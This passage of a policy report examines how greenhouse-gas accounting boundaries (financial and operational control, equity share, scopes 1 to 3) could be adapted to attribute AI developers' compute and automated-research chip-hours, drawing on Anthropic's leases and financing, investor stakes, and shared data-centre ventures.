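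Option B comes closest to a workload test because the right of use includes the right to decide what the asset is used for. It still leaves out cloud services, where the developer makes the same decisions but cannot identify particular chips as the ones it uses. This omission is tolerable for emissions because the cloud firm still reports the electricity, but it could leave a large part of the activity out of a figure for automated research.

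Option A also has a problem on the owner's side, because in an operating lease the owner keeps the chips on its balance sheet while the customer records a right-of-use asset. Unless the rule specified which company's asset takes priority, both could report the 7.2 million chip-hours, and an industry total would count them twice.

The working group has not settled on an option. In an indicative poll, 13 of 42 members chose Option A, 9 chose Option B, 12 chose Option C and 8 abstained, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026). Option B had done much better in the boundaries subgroup, where it won 47 percent of 19 responses. By July, the staff had dropped a fourth option, under which a customer would follow the balance sheet but also check whether omitting its exempt leases would be misleading. They considered the check too complicated. It would have been useful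 for compute, because exempt leases can be very large.

### Leases in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows how little a developer may own. According to an industry newsletter's reading of the filing, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

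The two amounts are not directly comparable, because one is six months of spending and the other is years of future rent on leases that start between 2026 and 2028. A customer records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset becomes available to it, so none of the $321.4 billion was on Anthropic's balance sheet on 30 June. Nor does that figure measure how much compute Anthropic was using at the time. But the comparison shows that a rule based on owned chips would miss nearly all of the compute Anthropic is arranging, while a rule based on the balance sheet would include much of it as the leases begin.

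The filing lists about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments separately from the leases. The leases include five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic Direct, the programme in which partners run dedicated sites for Anthropic, also relies on leasing chips. Most of the large cloud contracts seem to be purchases rather than leases. Kahn reported at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including deals to lease chips. If the accounts treated every cloud purchase as a service, Option A would leave out contracts worth more than 60 percent of the $750 billion.

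That percentage is only a rough guide to the compute involved. The number of chip-hours a dollar buys varies by contract, and something sold as a cloud service can be a lease for accounting purposes. The categories in the filing also overlap, so they can't safely be added together. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amended prospectus of 2 November gives a combined figure of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases. Because that figure combines the two, it can't be used to determine how much of the compute would fall inside a boundary based on leases.

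The 12-month exemption could matter a lot for Anthropic. The company's short-term compute in the third quarter came to $5.0 billion, almost as much as its entire second-quarter compute bill, which Forlini puts at $5.6 billion. If the short-term commitments lasted no more than a year, Anthropic could keep them off its balance sheet even if they were leases. A developer short of capacity might buy this kind of compute to speed up its research, and under Option A its reported figure would not change.

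The agreements with SpaceX are harder to classify. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison, calls them "Cloud Services Agreements", but accountants classify a contract by the rights it gives, not its title. Anthropic can use all of the first Colossus site, which suggests an identified asset if SpaceX can't readily substitute other chips. The two companies share Colossus II, so the answer there would depend on whether Anthropic has its own physically separate part.

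Even if the agreements were leases, the 90-day notice clause in the May terms might make them short-term leases. Lease accounting counts only the period for which a contract is enforceable, and if both sides can leave without a significant penalty, that period may be no longer than the notice period. An arrangement worth nearly $45 billion over its full term could therefore have qualified for the short-term lease exemption. The later agreements pushed back the earliest exit, which could change whether they qualify even though the chips would run the same workloads.

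### The vehicle that owns Anthropic's chips

Some of Anthropic's leased chips belong to a special-purpose vehicle. 董's Chinese news report, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, cites a Bloomberg report of 6 June 2026 that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone had completed the vehicle's $35 billion financing. The vehicle uses the money to buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic. Three days later, 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* gave a similar account, based on the *Financial Times*, and described the deal as the first on a platform set up by Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone.

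Investors lent the vehicle about $34.5 billion in three layers, and Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in $800 million of equity, which in effect made Atlas the owner. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying for long enough, the vehicle would sell the chips, and Broadcom would cover any remaining shortfall on the safest $30 billion of debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that such a promise makes the debt cheaper, because Broadcom has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic.

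The vehicle would probably be a variable interest entity under US rules, because equity is only about 2 percent of its funding. Deciding who should consolidate it takes judgement, because Atlas SP owns it, Broadcom could bear large losses, and Anthropic decides how the chips are used. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article from the investment platform Augment, described the deal before it closed as an "off-balance-sheet chip lease", which suggests that Anthropic was not expected to consolidate the vehicle.

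That phrase could mislead readers about compute. If Anthropic doesn't consolidate the vehicle, Anthropic's accounts exclude the vehicle's debts. But a five-year lease of specific chips would still appear on Anthropic's balance sheet once the chips were available, and Anthropic would count their use under Option A, so the vehicle alone doesn't put the compute outside Anthropic's boundary. The compute would be outside if the same investors had bought the same chips and a cloud firm had then sold Anthropic a service running on them.

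Consolidation would still matter for chips that the vehicle owned but did not lease to Anthropic. If the vehicle took back 2,000 chips after a default and rented them to a bank, a company that consolidated the vehicle would have to include the bank's compute in its total, whereas under a workload test the bank would report it.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom can also fund Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes. Broadcom may therefore supply the chips, guarantee the loans that paid for them and lend Anthropic the rent, without choosing which experiments run on them. A later financing provides $63 billion for Broadcom chips and network components for Anthropic, according to Law360's *3 Firms Steer Landmark $63B AI Financing Structure*. Funds managed by Macquarie will also join GIC, Singapore's sovereign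 wealth fund, in owning a platform of data centres developed for Anthropic. A rule that attributed compute to whoever financed it would have to divide one cluster among many companies, most of which could say little about how it is used.

### Which company in a group should report

Financial control has a clear advantage when a developer has subsidiaries. If the developer moved its research agents into a new company that it controlled, its consolidated compute figure would stay the same. Under a rule that covered only the legal entity named as the developer, the same move would take the research out of the report.

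The other difficulty is deciding which company in a corporate group should report. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI, which develops Grok, is now part of SpaceX. Consolidated accounts cover the whole group, so the draft, read literally, would have Alphabet and SpaceX report. Their totals would include many kinds of computing unrelated to AI research.

Suppose a parent company's chips run for 100 million chip-hours in a month. Its AI laboratory uses 20 million of those chip-hours, including 10 million for automated research. Automated research is then 10 percent of the parent's compute and 50 percent of the laboratory's. If the laboratory doubled its automated research by cutting all its other work, the share would rise to 100 percent of the laboratory's compute but only 20 percent of the parent's. If the parent's other businesses also used more compute, the parent's percentage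 might not rise at all.

If only the laboratory reported its compute, there would be gaps. Google DeepMind was formed in 2023 from DeepMind, a London company, and Google Brain, a team inside Google, so its work may not match the accounts of any single legal entity. Another part of the group may own the chips and either charge the laboratory for them or let it use them for free. Consolidation cancels out any internal charge, so the published accounts contain no figure for the laboratory's compute.

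It would be better to make the parent responsible for the report and require a separate figure for each AI developer in the group, divided by activity. The parent can get records from every subsidiary, and a regulator could hold one company responsible if the report omitted some compute. The report would also include jobs run by a research team outside the laboratory. SpaceX would report the compute it used to develop Grok, with the capacity it rented to Anthropic on a separate line.

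Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries economic rights. The 2004 definition requires control for economic benefit, so these shares alone would probably not give either body financial control, and Anthropic would report as the parent of its own group. A rule based only on votes could make the founders' company the reporting parent, although it would have no compute records of its own.

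### The case for the accounts, and the case against

The best argument for financial control is that auditors already check much of the boundary, including which subsidiaries a company consolidates and how it treats its leases. Directors also face legal penalties if they knowingly publish false accounts. A developer that told investors it controlled a subsidiary would have trouble telling an AI regulator otherwise.

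A shared boundary would also help with Metric 13, the capital share of research spending. Its compute costs and total research costs should cover the same group of companies, and using the accounts' boundary for both can ensure that they do. GHG Protocol makes a similar argument about comparing emissions with financial results. It also notes that the main mandatory reporting standards, IFRS S1 and the European ESRS 1, generally require sustainability reports to use the same boundary as the company's accounts.

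These benefits have limits. Financial auditors check what a developer paid and owes, not how many chip-hours went to its research agents. Many private developers do not publish consolidated accounts, so outsiders could not use those accounts to check a public compute figure, although a regulator could demand them in confidence. Some deals are hard to trace even through public companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its filings with the US securities regulator.

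The more serious objection is that a change in contract terms can move compute into or out of the boundary while the research continues as before. Suppose a developer leases the 10,000-chip cluster for two years, then renegotiates so that the cloud firm can swap the chips whenever that would save money. If the new right is substantive, the contract becomes a service contract instead of a lease. The developer's figure under Option A would fall from 7.2 million chip-hours to zero, even though its agents might keep working without interruption. A reader could easily mistake the fall for a slowdown in automation.

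Auditors would limit the crudest versions of this. A right to swap chips does not count if the cloud firm could never use it, and a developer can't make a five-year lease short-term by splitting it into eleven-month terms that it plans to renew. But large cloud firms have many similar chips, so they may want a real right to substitute them for good commercial reasons. The figure could therefore change even if nobody was trying to avoid a reporting rule. Members of the working group raised the same concern in July about short-term leases, which can produce emissions much like those of long-term ones. One member thought a company with clear operational control over a leased asset should have to report the asset's emissions whatever the accounting treatment.

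### The draft's second layer

The draft recommends two layers of reporting. A company would first report everything under its financial control. If this did not give a fair picture, the company would separately report emissions that it controlled operationally but not financially, and leave them out of the main total. Companies that departed from the recommended approach would have to explain why.

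Support for keeping this second layer separate from the main inventory has grown. At an earlier meeting, 17 of 45 members wanted it kept separate and 23 wanted it included. In July, 22 of 41 fully supported the latest text, which keeps it separate, and 7 more supported it with minor edits. Seven opposed it and 5 abstained. An earlier version called for reporting the extra emissions when financial control "fails" to give a fair picture, while the latest calls for reporting them when they would help to give one. One member preferred the earlier wording because an auditor could test it more easily.

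For compute, reporting both layers would improve on using the balance sheet alone. If the cluster moved from a lease to a service, its 7.2 million chip-hours would move from one line to the other and still be reported. But the second layer is only recommended, so a developer that wanted a low figure could leave it out and give a reason. The second layer also depends on how operational control is defined, and under the data-centre reading the developer's second line would be empty. A compute rule would therefore have to require the second layer and define it by the workload test.

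Adding the two layers could still give too high a total, because a company may have financial control over chips that others use. Suppose a developer leases 10,000 chips and uses another 10,000 through a cloud service, and all of them run all month. It sublets 2,000 of the leased chips to another company but keeps the whole lease on its balance sheet. The financial layer and the second layer are each 7.2 million chip-hours, for a total of 14.4 million. The developer's own jobs used only 12.96 million, because the subtenant used the other 1.44 million.

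A comparison proposed in the draft could fix this. Companies that depart from the recommended approach would compare what they control financially with what they control operationally. In July, 31 of 38 members supported recommending that these companies publish the results. A developer could make the same comparison for compute, starting with the 7.2 million chip-hours on its balance sheet, subtracting the subtenant's 1.44 million and adding the 7.2 million from the cloud service. An auditor could compare the first figure with the lease in the accounts, the second with the sublease, and the third with the cloud firm's record of the capacity it supplied. The developer's logs would still be needed to determine how much of the resulting 12.96 million chip-hours was automated research.

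## Equity share, investor partners and joint ventures

Under either kind of control, a company normally counts all of an operation or none of it, whereas equity share lets several companies each count a part. A company's ownership percentage reflects its share of the operation's gains and losses, which may have little to do with how much it uses the operation's chips. This could limit the method's value for AI developers, although it looks promising because the firms that supply their chips often own some of their shares.

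### The formula and its purpose

A company that uses equity share multiplies the quantity at each operation by the percentage it owns, then adds up the results:

company's total = sum over operations of (ownership percentage × quantity)

Suppose a company owns all of a data centre that runs 5 million chip-hours and 40 percent of another that runs 10 million. Its total is 5 million plus 4 million, or 9 million chip-hours.

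To find its equity share of a venture held through a subsidiary, a company multiplies the ownership percentages at each level. WBCSD's *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, a chapter of the 2004 text, gives the example of Holland Industries, a fictional chemicals group. The group owns 83 percent of a subsidiary that owns half of a joint venture, so it counts 41.5 percent of the venture's emissions.

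The percentage is meant to reflect economic interest, which is the company's rights to the risks and rewards of the operation. It normally equals legal ownership. But if a partner with half the shares were entitled to 70 percent of the profits and bore 70 percent of the losses, it would count 70 percent of the emissions.

WBCSD gives two main reasons for offering the equity share approach. A company that profits from an activity should arguably take responsibility for the emissions, and a minority shareholder might one day have to pay its part of the cost of complying with climate rules. The oil company BP used equity share to report its emissions. It either got emissions data from the companies that ran its joint operations or calculated emissions from their activity data. This extra work is a drawback of the approach, because a shareholder without control may struggle to get good data.

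As an exception to the formula, a company counts none of the emissions from a "fixed asset investment", a holding that gives it neither financial control nor significant influence over the other company's policies. For example, Holland Industries owns 1 percent of Syntal and counts none of its emissions.

### The plan to drop equity share

GHG Protocol proposed dropping equity share in December 2025, noting that only 2 percent of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 through CDP, which runs a global disclosure system, had chosen it. Dropping it would also make companies' figures easier to compare.

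Ownership would still matter in scope 3, category 15 (investments), where a company would report its percentage share of the emissions from any business it partly owned but did not control.

The plan had not been dropped as of July 2026. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026) reports that 72 percent of the boundaries subgroup, 86 percent of the full working group and all 11 responding members of the standards board supported the whole package of boundary changes. According to the same slides, the European Union plans to let companies choose among all three approaches. A company could then use equity share in its European report but have to recalculate its emissions to conform to the new GHG Protocol standard. The working group considered an exemption for companies whose local law requires a different approach, but left it out after strong opposition.

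At the July meeting, GHG Protocol staff acknowledged that emissions from minority stakes may get less prominence if they are moved to the investments category. Under the December draft, companies could also leave out up to 5 percent of their required scope 3 emissions, so a large company might omit a small stake.

### Amazon and Google as owners of Anthropic

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two biggest corporate shareholders, also rent it chips, resell its models and sell rival AI (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). In its November 2026 filing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent after the share offering, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

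Anthropic's compute contracts are separate from its investors' shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, and Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google committed in April to invest up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones, and that a contract capped Google's stake at 15 percent. With such a cap, Google could double the compute it supplied without changing its ownership percentage.

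Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic and owns part of the company, but Anthropic owns none of Amazon's data centres. Under the equity share approach, Amazon would therefore report a share of Anthropic's research, while Anthropic would not report any of Amazon's chips.

The size of that slice depends on what quantity is multiplied by the percentage, and the formula doesn't specify this. Suppose a supplier owns 14.7 percent of a developer and rents it the 10,000-chip cluster, where the developer's agents use 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. The table shows what each company would count, in millions of chip-hours.

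| Quantity attributed to each company before applying percentages | Supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Work done on chips the company owns | 7.2 | 0 |
| Work the company directs | 1.06 | 7.2 |

If companies report the work done on chips they own, the supplier counts the whole cluster's compute and the developer has none of it to divide among its shareholders. If they instead report the work they direct, the developer counts 7.2 million chip-hours and the supplier counts 14.7 percent of them. So equity share works for rented compute only if another rule has already attributed the compute to the developer.

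Emissions reporters have had such a rule, but it does not help much here. *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, the version of the 2004 chapter used by the US government programme Climate Leaders, applies the same lease rule to equity share as to financial control. A developer would therefore report none of the compute it uses under an ordinary rental or cloud contract.

The investments category has a similar problem. Under *2.3 Control Approach*, a guide from the accounting firm Deloitte, an investor considers its percentage of a venture's scope 1 and 2 emissions. But a developer that uses a cloud service usually reports the electricity in its own scope 3, so an investor following the guide would miss it. According to Terrascope, which sells carbon-accounting software, the proposed rules would add the scope 3 emissions of the company invested in. Amazon would then count some of its own data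 centres' emissions twice, once because it runs them and again because it owns part of a customer.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, counting securities that could convert into shares. Under an agreement announced at the same time, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft. Any shares OpenAI has since issued to other investors would have reduced Microsoft's percentage.

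OpenAI also buys compute from other suppliers. Amazon announced that OpenAI had committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. If OpenAI's agents used 10 million chip-hours of that capacity and Microsoft still owned 27 percent of OpenAI, Microsoft would count 2.7 million chip-hours of research that it neither directed nor hosted. The chips would belong to Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors.

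That figure might interest an official who wanted to know which companies profit from automated research, but it would be a poor guide to who could slow the research down.

### Shares without votes and notes that become shares

Even the ownership percentage can be hard to settle. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares carry economic rights but generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The equity share formula does not include voting rights, so Amazon would seem to count 14.7 percent of Anthropic's compute, and the founders' company would seem to count none for its special voting share.

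But votes matter for the fixed asset investment exception, because a shareholder without them may lack significant influence. A company with significant influence over another usually records its share of the other company's profits and losses; otherwise, it usually revalues the holding as its price changes. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $12.3 billion from revaluing its Anthropic holdings after a funding round, according to Nolan. This suggests that Amazon accounts for the stake as an investment without significant influence. If so, it would count 0 percent under the 2004 text. Microsoft has recorded its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so it would count its full percentage.

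The two companies are in similar positions as suppliers, so it would be odd if their accounting decided whether the research counts. Amazon might also have more influence over Anthropic than its lack of votes suggests. When US accountants judge influence, they consider technological dependence and large transactions between the companies, and Anthropic depends on Amazon for a great deal of compute.

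Convertible notes are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Technopolis News reported that Amazon still holds some of Anthropic's notes and that converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, and Anthropic's offering price was $83. Because the discount is so large, Amazon already stands to gain or lose almost as if it owned the shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the notes "de facto converted" and attributes Anthropic's roughly $80 billion first-half loss to revaluing them as its stock rose.

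The 2004 text puts economic substance ahead of legal form, which is a good argument for using 23.8 percent now. A company that used legal ownership would wait for the conversion before using that figure. If Anthropic's agents used 7.2 million chip-hours a month, Amazon's share would then rise from 1.06 million to 1.71 million chip-hours, even though the agents' usage had not changed. Google's stake would fall from 13.7 to about 12.2 percent if nothing else changed, because the conversion would increase the total number of shares.

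More suppliers are also taking stakes. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the offering, and Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion. Many of these holdings will be too small to give significant influence, so the companies would probably count nothing for them.

### Credits and cheap compute

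An investor can pay for shares with credits for compute on its own cloud instead of cash. The developer spends the credits as it runs jobs. According to news reports in 2023, a large part of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI took this form.

Credits don't necessarily distort a developer's accounts. If the developer issues $200 million of shares for credits that would cost $200 million on the market, it can record the credits at that value and then record a cost as it uses them. Treating the credits as free or putting the wrong value on them would distort the accounts.

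Discounts are harder to see. Suppose the market price is $2.50 per chip-hour, but an investor charges the developer $1.50. If the developer uses 100 million chip-hours for research, it pays $150 million instead of $250 million. An outsider who divided that spending by the market price would estimate 60 million chip-hours, which is 40 percent too low.

The discount would also affect Metric 13, the capital share of research spending. If staff and everything else cost $150 million, compute is 50 percent of research spending at the discounted price and 62.5 percent at the market price. A developer that lost its discount could therefore appear to have automated more of its research.

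An outsider could also overestimate a developer's compute use from its spending. An investor might pay a generous price for shares while the developer agrees to pay above the market rate for chips, which would inflate the developer's compute spending. Large investments and large cloud contracts between the same two companies make this possible, but they don't show that it has happened.

Counting chip-hours avoids these problems, because an hour of running a chip counts the same whether the developer paid cash, used a credit or got a discount. For Metric 13, a developer could value compute from its investors at the price an unrelated customer would pay, and disclose the difference between that price and what it paid. Estimating that price would sometimes require judgement, especially for a new chip that only one supplier sells.

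### Joint ventures

In a joint venture, two or more companies share a business. The 2004 text has a special rule for ventures under joint financial control, where the partners must agree on financial policy. Each partner counts its ownership percentage of the venture's emissions, even if it uses the financial control approach everywhere else.

Deloitte works through four ventures involving a fictional Company A. Each equity share in the table is the product of the holdings down the ownership chain, and the other two columns are Deloitte's results.

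| Who controls the venture | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares financial control and sets operating policies | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A has financial control, its partner sets operating policies, and A's side owns 75% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| A's side lacks financial control but sets operating policies | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| A has financial control, its partner sets operating policies, and A owns half | 50% | 100% | 0% |

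Company A's ownership is fairly similar in all four cases, but the share it reports under the control approach ranges from 0% to 100%. The equity share approach gives steadier results, which is an advantage if a contract leaves control unclear.

A joint venture can also be left out of every partner's figure. Under the 2004 text, if a jointly controlled venture sets its own operating policies, no partner using operational control counts the venture's emissions. Suppose two developers each own half of a company that runs the 10,000-chip cluster for their shared research, and the company sets its own operating policies. Both developers would report zero chip-hours for the cluster, and the 7.2 million chip-hours it used would appear only if the company itself had to report.

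The December 2025 draft could create the same gap under financial control. The 2004 rule assigns each developer 3.6 million chip-hours. The draft excludes unconsolidated joint ventures from scopes 1 and 2, so each developer's half would move to the investments category. A regulator who added up only the developers' main figures would miss the cluster. If the two developers owned the chips directly rather than through a company, their accounts would generally include their portions, and the compute might stay in their main figures. GHG Protocol still has to develop examples for these arrangements.

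A workload test, with a written agreement for shared jobs, would solve this. The venture would report any jobs that belonged to neither developer.

### Meta's Hyperion

Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, shows that different companies can own, operate and use the same data centre. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of a joint venture to develop the campus, and Meta would own 20 percent. The partners planned to spend about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment.

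Meta agreed to manage the construction and the property, and to lease the whole campus once it was finished. The initial leases last four years, and Meta can extend them. Meta also promised the venture a capped payment if the campus lost too much value and Meta left within the first 16 years of operation. Meta does not consolidate the venture in its accounts.

The development budget covers no AI chips, so the venture's buildings and the chips inside them need separate treatment. Suppose the campus holds 100,000 chips that run continuously for a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. The table shows what Meta would count, before any special rule for leases, if it owned the chips and if the venture owned them.

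| Approach | Emissions from running the buildings | Chip-hours if Meta owns the chips | Chip-hours if the venture owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 20% | 72 million | 14.4 million |
| Financial control | 0% | 72 million | 0 |
| Operational control | 100% | 72 million | 72 million |

The financial control row assumes that Blue Owl's funds control the venture. If the partners had joint financial control, Meta would report 20 percent of the buildings' emissions and 14.4 million of the venture's chip-hours under the 2004 text. The operational control row is based on Meta's role as property manager and sole tenant, although the full management contract might give Blue Owl's funds more say over operations than the announcement suggests.

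Lease rules could change these results again. Under Option A from July 2026, Meta would count the emissions from using the buildings once the leases appeared on its balance sheet, and a similar rule for compute would cover any chips it leased from the venture. Its 20 percent stake would then not affect how much of its own use it reported.

Equity share gives the strangest result if the venture owns the chips. Blue Owl's funds would count 57.6 million chip-hours of AI work, while Meta would run all the jobs but count a quarter as many chip-hours. If Meta sold its 20 percent stake to another investor and stayed on as tenant, its count would drop to zero that day, even though it would still be running every job.

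### Stargate is several arrangements

OpenAI has used the name Stargate for data-centre sites with different owners and contracts. In January 2025 it described Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, with equity from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, but that announcement doesn't establish who owns any particular site.

The first site, in Abilene, Texas, for example, is owned by a joint venture whose announced partners were the developer Crusoe, funds managed by Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the site, equips it with chips and supplies computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI is there much like any AI developer that rents a large cluster, and by equity share it would count none of the site's compute unless it owned part of the joint venture or of the chips.

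Other sites involve SoftBank or partners outside the United States, and the ownership of those sites may differ. A reporting rule that treated "Stargate" as one operation could assign OpenAI a share of a site in which it has no stake, or omit one it partly owns. The developer should list each site separately and name the legal owner of the buildings, the owner of the chips and the company that runs the jobs.

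### Would every chip-hour count once?

The best argument for equity share is that it can divide a shared operation's compute without gaps or overlaps. The owners' stakes add up to 100%, so if each owner reports its percentage of the compute, the reports add up to the total. Two developers that owned a cluster 60 to 40 would report 4.32 million and 2.88 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours, and they would not have to argue about which of them had the most power over it. These figures might also match each developer's use, if their contract gave them chip time in proportion to their stakes.

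This works only if all the owners report and use the same method. It could work for a venture between two developers, but it fails for a company with thousands of shareholders. If Amazon and Google alone reported their 28.4 percent of Anthropic's 7.2 million chip-hours, the total would be about 2 million. More than 5 million would go unreported, because they would belong to shareholders such as employees and pension funds, who would never file a compute report. If Anthropic reported as well, the total would be about 9.2 million, because Amazon and Google would be counting research that Anthropic had already reported. A regulator could avoid the overlap by leaving shareholders' shares out of the total, but the total would then come entirely from Anthropic's own report.

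A more basic objection is that the percentages don't show who directs the research. The developer with 40 percent of the shared cluster might run 90 percent of the jobs in a busy month. Under equity share, it would report 2.88 million chip-hours although its agents had used 6.48 million, and the other developer would report six times its actual use. The industry total would be right, but anyone watching one company for signs of automation would be misled.

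In 2004, WBCSD expected governments to require reporting by operational control in most cases, because the operator usually has to comply with the law. It also thought control was more suitable for tracking performance, because managers can answer only for what they control. Both points apply equally to research agents.

Equity share would also spread sensitive information. To report their shares of Anthropic's automated research, Amazon and Google would need to know how much of it there was, and both compete with Anthropic. BP could ask the operator of an oil field for its emissions without learning much about the operator's next product, but a rival could infer from a monthly figure for automated research when a developer was speeding up.

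Ownership data is still useful. A developer could report its compute by use and separately list the suppliers that hold its shares or convertible notes, with their percentages, the capacity they provide and any credits or discounts. An official could then see when one company supplied chips to two competing developers and owned part of both. Nobody would have to multiply chip-hours by ownership percentages, and the investors would not need to see the developer's research logs.

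## Scopes 1, 2 and 3 translated to compute

Equity share divides an operation's emissions among its owners, whereas the scopes let several companies each report the same emissions in full, under different headings. Scopes could suit a cluster that different companies own, run and use, as long as readers know which figures they can add together.

### The emissions definitions

The Scope 3 Standard, which GHG Protocol published in 2011, separates direct from indirect emissions. Direct emissions, or scope 1, come from sources that the reporting company owns or controls. Indirect emissions result from the company's activities but come from sources that another company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers indirect emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, whether upstream (from what the company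 buys) or downstream (mainly from what it sells).

Suppose a power station emits one tonne of carbon dioxide to supply an office's refrigerators. The station counts the tonne in scope 1 and the office counts it in scope 2. The refrigerators' manufacturer and the shop that sold them both count it in scope 3. The GHG Protocol intends this overlap because each company can reduce the emissions in a different way. For example, the station can burn cleaner fuel and the manufacturer can build a more efficient refrigerator.

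Two companies should not both count the same tonne of emissions in scope 1, or both count it in scope 2. They can reliably avoid this only if they draw their organizational boundaries in the same way, which the two owners of the power plant in the earlier example did not. Two companies can both count the same tonne in scope 3, so GHG Protocol advises against adding up companies' scope 3 figures to get a regional total. A single company can add its own three scopes together because they don't overlap within one report.

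Scope 3 has 15 categories, and five of them matter for AI developers.

| Scope 3 category | Emissions the company counts | Nearest case for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Those from producing what it buys, up to delivery | Cloud services, data from contractors, calls to another developer's model |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | Those from assets it leases from others, if not in scopes 1 or 2 | Leased chips outside its boundary |
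| 11. Use of sold products | Those from customers' use of its products | Its model running on another company's chips |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Those from assets it owns and leases to others | Chips it sublets |
| 15. Investments | Its share of those from businesses it finances or partly owns | A stake in another developer |

### A version for compute

GHG Protocol wrote the scopes for emissions. The translation below is an original construction and not part of any standard or proposal.

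| Scope | Compute equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs the developer directs on chips it runs itself |
| 2 | Jobs the developer directs on chips it pays another company to run |
| 3 | Jobs that others direct, either to supply the developer or with its models |

A developer directs a job if it decides that the job should run, as in the workload test. Scopes 1 and 2 together therefore equal the developer's compute under that test. Separating them shows an auditor where to find a second record. The supplier of scope 2 compute knows how much capacity it provided, but for scope 1 the developer may be the only company with records of use.

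This version puts rented compute in scope 2, whereas emissions reports usually put cloud services in the customer's scope 3. Schneider Electric's *Recommended Inventory for Data Center Scope 3 GHG Emissions Reporting* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells data-centre equipment, follows the usual practice. Scope 2 is the better match for compute because renting chips is more like buying electricity. The developer buys an input by the hour and decides what to do with it.

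The other departure is that the compute version puts rented-out chips in the cloud firm's scope 3, as downstream leased assets. A power station counts the emissions from the electricity it sells in its scope 1. If cloud firms did the same with chip-hours, anyone adding up scopes 1 and 2 across the industry would count every rented chip-hour twice.

At the hypothetical site that SpaceX and Anthropic shared for a month, SpaceX would report 28.8 million chip-hours in scope 1 for training Grok, and Anthropic would report 43.2 million in scope 2. Together these equal the 72 million chip-hours used at the site. SpaceX would also list Anthropic's 43.2 million in scope 3, where nobody would add them to the total. If SpaceX instead reported all 72 million in scope 1, as a power station does with its emissions, the industry total would be 115.2 million because Anthropic's chip-hours would be counted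 twice.

### Training data from contractors

A developer may pay a contractor for training data that the contractor's AI systems write or check. If the contractor decides which jobs to run and delivers a finished dataset, its compute belongs in the developer's scope 3 as a purchased service. If the developer sets the goal and the budget and can cancel individual runs, the contractor is only submitting the developer's jobs, and their compute belongs in scope 2. A developer could try to lower its scope 2 total by rewording the contract, so an auditor should ask who could have stopped the runs.

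Contractors may also sell the same data to several customers. Suppose a contractor uses 300,000 chip-hours to make a dataset and sells it to three developers. If each developer counts all of the compute, their scope 3 figures add up to 900,000 chip-hours. If they divide it equally, each counts 100,000. Either method would show whether one developer was relying more on outside data, if the developer used it consistently.

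The contractor's own report would be enough for an industry total, but a small contractor might not have to file one, since AI laws often apply only to large developers. In that case the developers' scope 3 figures would be the only record of the 300,000 chip-hours.

A contractor might use the developer's own model to write the data. The developer would already have counted that compute as external deployment in scope 1 or 2, and the rule against overlap within one report means it should not count the same compute again in scope 3. The total would be correct, but the "external deployment" label would be misleading, because compute that appeared to serve a customer was helping to build the developer's next model. A developer that knows about such work should report the compute on a separate line.

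### Research agents that run on a rival's model

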